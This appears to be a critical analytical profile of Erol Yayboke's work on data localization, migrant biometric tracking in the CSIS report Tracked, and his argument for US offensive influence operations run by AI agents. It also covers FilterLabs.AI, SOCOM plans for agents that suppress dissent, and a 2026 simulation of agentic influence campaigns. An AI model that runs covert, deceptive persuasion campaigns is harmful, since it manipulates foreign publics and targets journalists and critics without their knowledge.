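Governments usually defended such rules on grounds of national security. Yayboke and Sheppard, in *The Real National Security Concerns over Data Localization*, replied that the rules were often about control and could make countries less safe. They gave three reasons:

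- Police and security services can reach data more easily when it sits on a local server, and can use it against journalists, activists and minorities.
- Investigators in different countries find it harder to share evidence. The treaties they rely on mostly date from before the internet became widespread, and foreign requests to the United States had already risen by an estimated 60 percent in a decade.
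- A company that must run a data centre in every country has more buildings, equipment and staff to protect, which gives hackers more ways in.

They accepted that some limits make sense. South Korea has good reason to keep its citizens' data from North Korea, and India and the United States had valid worries about Chinese companies. They therefore wanted the US government to allow restrictions only for a specific and compelling reason, consider a federal law on privacy or data governance, and agree on a common approach with its allies. They admitted this might not persuade other democracies, let alone authoritarian governments.

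Their argument about security is strongest on hacking, which harms everyone. It is less persuasive on intelligence. They warned that localization could weaken traditional American intelligence networks, but a foreign government might consider that a good reason to adopt it. In 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down a data transfer agreement with the United States because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Yayboke and Sheppard discussed the ruling, but they focused more on governments that want to watch their own citizens than on those that want to stop Washington from watching them.

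Facebook also funded this work, as CSIS disclosed, and the conclusion matched the company's commercial interest. That interest was plainer than in 2020, since Facebook moves personal data across borders every day and localization would raise its costs. The case against localization does not depend on Facebook, however, and many economists and civil liberties groups have made it.

American policy has since become more restrictive. In October 2023, at World Trade Organization talks, the United States withdrew its support for rules on the free flow of data. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban. Yayboke and Sheppard had warned that attempts to keep user data from companies in rival countries would give other governments an argument for localization.

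### Tracking migrants

In December 2022 Yayboke combined his work on migration and technology in *Tracked*, a digital CSIS report with Marti Flacks, Lauren Burke and Anastasia Strouboulis. *Tracked* follows two fictional migrants whose journeys the authors assembled from public sources and expert interviews. Ana flees political persecution in Nicaragua and hopes to claim asylum in the United States. Mariama leaves rural Senegal to join her husband in Spain.

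Officials in Honduras and Guatemala take Ana's photograph and fingerprints. Mexican officials scan her passport and fingerprints and turn her away. She slips across the border, but police detain her and record her again at a kiosk the United States paid for. When she reaches Texas on a second attempt, American officials already have her details. In September 2021, their database held more than 270 million identities and 3.2 billion fingerprint images.

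Officials use Mariama's data against her more directly. A border post in the Gambia scans her identity card, and a company in Senegal takes her fingerprints for a Spanish visa, which she does not get. She travels by boat towards the Canary Islands and destroys her papers on a smuggler's advice. After a naval patrol rescues her, Spanish officials use her fingerprints to find both earlier records. They reject her asylum claim and deport her. She later tries to climb the fences around Ceuta, a Spanish city on the Moroccan coast, where a thermal camera detects her and officials again identify her by her fingerprints.

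The authors accepted that governments have a right to manage their borders, but they complained that migrants rarely know who holds their data, who else can see it or what protects it. For instance, under the 2019 agreements between the United States and three Central American countries, a system meant to catch smugglers and other criminals could share data on everyone who crossed a border.

Ana and Mariama are invented, so their stories show how the systems can connect, but not how often they do or how many people suffer as a result. When Mariama enters Mauritania, border guards look at her card without scanning it, yet the conclusion counts that crossing among the places that collected her data. The authors also wrote that the United States had stopped enforcing Title 42, a pandemic rule for turning migrants away, as of 21 December 2022. But the Supreme Court kept the rule in force, and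 it lasted until May 2023.

*Tracked* also shows the limits of the definition Yayboke wrote with Brannen. That definition depends on a leader with authoritarian tendencies, but the United States and the European Union paid for much of the equipment in the two stories without needing one. A definition based on practices would cover these systems more easily. A year earlier, in his article on the Afghan evacuation, Yayboke had urged agencies to connect their records to find beds for refugees. The same kind of connection lets Spain identify and deport Mariama. He and his co-authors called for "special care" over migrants' rights, but did not propose specific limits on who may see such data or how long governments may keep it.

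## What has he done since, and what does he say about AI agents?

By September 2025 Yayboke had left the CSIS staff and become chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, a company that uses AI to track what people in particular places are saying online. That month he argued that the United States should use AI agents to influence audiences abroad, mainly by having the agents work out whom to reach and when. He proposed limits on their use but gave no evidence that the agents would change anyone's mind.

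It is unclear exactly when he changed jobs. He was still writing for CSIS about Venezuelan migrants in May 2023, so he probably moved to a non-resident post after that.

### FilterLabs.AI

Jonathan Teubner founded FilterLabs in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and still ran it in 2026. AI Business' *AI for Peace* gives the founding year as 2021, but *海外有望企業情報FilterLabs.AI* (2026), a profile by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, based on the company's own information, gives 2022. The company's software collects conversations that ordinary search engines miss, such as comments on regional news sites, and estimates which places people are talking about. JETRO lists possible uses in politics, sales, public safety and disaster response.

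One early product was Filter Russia, a free tool for following Russian attitudes to the war in Ukraine. Teubner told AI Business that the company looked at sources such as car forums and the messaging service Telegram, and that it was more interested in indirect speech than in direct statements. *AI sentiment analysis and Russia's war in Ukraine*, from Virginia Tech's Tech for Humanity Lab, notes that Russians who criticise the war risk punishment, so they may not answer pollsters honestly. It also describes FilterLabs' work on Buryatia, a region of Siberia, where the company concluded that government propaganda was losing its influence on local attitudes to mobilisation. But fear of punishment can also affect what people post online, so this method does not fully avoid the problem pollsters face.

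Another FilterLabs product, Talisman, was more closely related to persuasion. The company developed it with journalists, media analysts and "stratcom professionals", who plan messages for organisations or governments. According to MarTech Series' *FilterLabs.AI Unveils Talisman*, the company designed it to detect changes in what people say and do, predict further changes and measure the impact of campaigns.

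In January 2026 FilterLabs launched Ubiquity, which combines AI agents with human checks to find sources, verify them and work out where they come from. The company named the Development Intelligence Lab, an Australian think tank, as an early customer. The lab used Ubiquity to follow discussion of conflict, government and elections in Nepal, and its chief executive, Bridi Rice, said the work would have taken months by traditional methods. Her praise appeared in FilterLabs' publicity, so it is weak evidence of the product's accuracy.

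FilterLabs quoted Yayboke as its chief operating officer at the launch and again later that month, when it announced a second project with the think tank. He said that too many teams spent their time collecting and checking data instead of analysing it. These announcements are the latest evidence that he held the job, and it is unclear whether he still did in late 2026.

### The CSIS Futures Lab

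The Futures Lab at CSIS, where Yayboke is a fellow, uses statistics, AI and war games to study how conflict and competition between states may develop. It also adapts large language models to questions of security and foreign policy, using software from the company Scale AI.

CSIS's Futures Lab listed ten funders in mid-2025. Three were US government agencies: USAID and the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The companies included Lockheed Martin, General Atomics, Scale AI and Meta, which had also paid for some of Yayboke's earlier research. The UN's migration agency and the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, also contributed. Several of these funders develop, buy or sell military technology and could benefit from wider military use of AI, but Yayboke named no sponsor for his own commentary.

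He presented it as a follow-up to the lab's recent work on agentic warfare. In July 2025 the lab had published a report on that subject by Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer, who had written with Yayboke about the Afghan evacuation four years earlier.

### Whom to influence, and when

Yayboke argued in *Channeling Augustus* that America's rivals were already using AI to attack the country and undermine fragile democracies, while the United States made too little offensive use of it. Other commentators had focused on defence, or on what content the United States should produce. He agreed that both mattered, and wrote that American defences must always be better than rivals' attacks. But he thought they had neglected the questions of who should receive a message and when.

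The title refers to the Roman emperor Augustus, who used propaganda to consolidate his power and promote the idea of a Roman peace. Yayboke said Augustus chose his audience and moment well and used the latest technology of his day, such as custom gold coins. He admitted that the analogy had limits, since Augustus may not have worried much about harm to civilians.

Choosing an audience has become harder because the internet is more divided, as Yayboke and Sheppard warned in 2021. China, Russia and Iran censor heavily, and an outsider may not know which sites people use or whom they listen to. Yayboke thought chatbots and search engines could not reliably find good sources on their own. He proposed that agents find the sources and keep the list up to date, with people checking their choices. Other agents would follow the discussion, summarise it for commanders, point out sudden changes and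 suggest when and where to release a message. He said agents could also write the messages.

Yayboke described what AI agents could do, but he reported no trial or measured effect. A message plausibly works better if it reaches the right people at the right time. It is harder to accept that agents can identify those people and moments in a closed society well enough to change what people think or do.

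His claim about rivals has better support. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes reports that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of Congress. By May 2024, OpenAI had found Iranian, Chinese and Russian groups using its tools for covert campaigns, though none had been particularly successful.

Yayboke's complaint that defence got most of the attention is truer of the commentators than of the government. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America’s next information war* reported in October 2025 that the administration had that year cut back the offices that tracked foreign influence, including the Foreign Malign Influence Center and an FBI task force. Officials said the offices had infringed on Americans' free speech and that the country's ability to counter foreign influence had never been stronger. Yayboke did not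 discuss these cuts, although they are directly relevant to his condition that defence come first.

### The limits he set

Yayboke wanted the United States to conduct these operations ethically, and set four main limits:

- The United States should not use the tools on its own population.
- Messages should never encourage, condone or excuse harm to civilians.
- People should have control at several points in the process.
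- The United States should not divide the internet any further.

He also suggested that planners use AI to simulate thousands of possible outcomes so they could spot risks to civilians in advance. Jim Ludes and Mark Jacobson interviewed him for the Active Measures Newsletter Podcast, from the Pell Center at Salve Regina University. The episode, *Agentic Offensive Information Ops with Erol Yayboke*, is billed as a conversation about how AI agents could contribute to "effective and even ethical" offensive operations.

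Yayboke's rule on civilian harm leaves room for deception, since he did not require messages to be true or to reveal who sent them. He wrote that the United States "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets who show no restraint themselves. According to The Intercept, Reuters revealed in 2024 that the Pentagon had secretly run social media accounts that called China's Sinovac vaccine fake, though the World Health Organization had described it as safe and effective. A planner could have defended the posts under Yayboke's rule by claiming that they attacked a rival's product and encouraged no harm to anyone, but people who believed them may have gone without a vaccine. A rule against false claims about health would have been clearer.

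The military wanted to do much more than choose an audience and a moment. In August 2025, shortly before Yayboke's commentary, The Intercept reported on a list of technology that U.S. Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included AI agents that could answer posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce material to support American messages. The command also wanted to access the profiles and networks of people who tried to discredit its messages, and to use what it found to influence them. Yayboke's limits would not clearly protect these people, who could include foreign journalists and researchers.

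The command said it wanted to use agents partly because events online moved too fast for its staff. This need for speed conflicts with Yayboke's demand for human control. Having a person approve every message would make the system much slower, but if people approve only the sources, agents may publish messages that nobody has read. Yayboke wanted people to check the sources, but he did not specify who should approve the messages. A spokesman for the command told The Intercept that its rules require human oversight and that its operations do not target Americans.

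American law and Pentagon policy already generally forbid the military from aiming propaganda at Americans. But posts written for foreign readers can easily reach the United States despite a ban on domestic use.

Andrew Lohn, a former technology director at the National Security Council, thought the level of concern should depend on how widely the military used such tools. He told The Intercept that he would not worry much if the military used them to mislead foreign soldiers about the time and place of a raid. Yayboke's proposal would be easier to defend if he had limited it to military audiences, but he wrote about influencing foreign societies more generally.

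### Would it work?

The experts who spoke to The Intercept were discussing the military's plans, but their arguments also apply to Yayboke's commentary. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the think tank RAND, said that China and Russia were running large influence campaigns with AI, and that the United States would probably need AI on the same scale to counter them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to presenting the technology only as a response to adversaries. She argued that the same system can attack or defend, so the United States could use it just as its rivals do. She also warned that AI agents make mistakes and that outsiders can take control of them. A campaign could then publish material its operators never intended.

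Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser at the Atlantic Council, doubted that the campaigns would achieve much. He said Russia had automated some of its own campaigns with AI and the result was "not very good". He feared that officials who knew little about a country would rely on AI to explain it, and that its answers would repeat what they already believed. This is a serious problem for Yayboke's plan, which depends on agents understanding an unfamiliar audience. Human checks would help only if the checkers knew the country well.

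Marcellino is right that rivals are using AI, but doing the same isn't necessarily the best response, since a government can also expose fake accounts or support independent reporting. Brooking's low opinion of the technology is out of date, because models have improved a great deal since August 2025. His worry about officials who want to hear good news still applies, as does Khlaaf's worry about security.

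Brooking also pointed to the American record. In 2022 researchers exposed a network of Twitter and Facebook accounts secretly run by U.S. Central Command. The accounts had spread bogus news articles with messages against Russia and Iran. The network had attracted little interest on either platform, and it embarrassed the Pentagon. From about 2008, Special Operations Command had more openly run foreign-language news sites, some of which acknowledged their military sponsor. Lawfare describes a heated debate over whether the sites had any effect, and Congress nominally ended their funding in 2014. A more recent online campaign got tens of millions of views, apparently through paid advertising, but views do not show that anyone was persuaded.

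A stranger case fits Yayboke's point about audience and timing. When North Korean soldiers in Russia began subscribing to adult performers online, the American company Black Iceberg asked the performers to open a refrigerator on camera or casually mention a doctor's appointment. The company hoped these glimpses of ordinary life would make an impression. Soon afterwards, according to Nextgov/FCW, a soldier told Ukrainian media that he wanted to go to a grocery store, and several performers recognised his voice. The company counted this as a success, but one soldier's remark doesn't prove that the videos gave him the idea. The operation also depended on people who already had the soldiers' attention, which an AI agent would first have to attract.

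Experiments on AI and persuasion avoid some of these problems. A 2024 study in the journal PNAS Nexus, cited by The Intercept, found that text from language models was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real covert propaganda from abroad. This finding supports the idea that AI can write persuasive messages, but Yayboke's main claim was about who receives them and when.

*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a whole campaign. The researchers simulated a network of 1,000 users and gave an attacker control of between zero and 45 percent of the accounts, running each setting five times. They tried three approaches: introducing a new narrative, amplifying a popular one, and answering a popular one with an opposing narrative.

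They measured reach as the share of ordinary users who read at least one of the attacker's messages. To measure changes in belief, they had a language model play each user reached and asked it how much it agreed with a statement before and after the user read the messages. They compared the answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Amplifying a popular narrative reached the most users, while opposing replies changed beliefs the most. A new narrative needed far more accounts. It reached over 80 percent of users when the attacker controlled 30 percent of the network. With only a few accounts, it mainly slowed a fall in agreement that was happening anyway.

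The two more successful approaches both began by observing the discussion, which fits Yayboke's advice to study an audience first. But Buitrago López and colleagues used a different topic for each approach and cautioned against treating the results as a general ranking. They did not compare well-timed messages with badly timed ones, and a real attacker would struggle to control 30 percent of a large network. Most importantly, a language model supplied the simulated users' beliefs, and it may be easier or harder to persuade than the people it imitates. The same doubt applies to the simulations that Yayboke recommended for spotting risks to civilians.

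### What FilterLabs could gain

Yayboke disclosed his post at FilterLabs at the end of the commentary, and he did not mention its products or urge the government to buy them. But the first step of his plan, in which agents find local sources and people check them, closely resembles the work of Ubiquity, which FilterLabs launched about four months later. His view that chatbots and search engines are not enough on their own also supports buying specialised tools. If the military or its contractors followed his advice, FilterLabs would be well placed to sell to them.

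The company's January 2026 announcements describe research and analysis, and do not mention running influence operations. But the two are closely related. In the launch announcement, FilterLabs quoted Rob Morello of Fraym, another data company, who said that understanding local narratives was "key to changing attitudes and behavior" and that Ubiquity solved the problem of how to understand them.

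Yayboke's job gives him practical knowledge of these tools and a reason to promote them. It may also have given him access to better evidence than he used. FilterLabs had advertised Talisman as a way to measure the impact of campaigns, but he cited no results from it.
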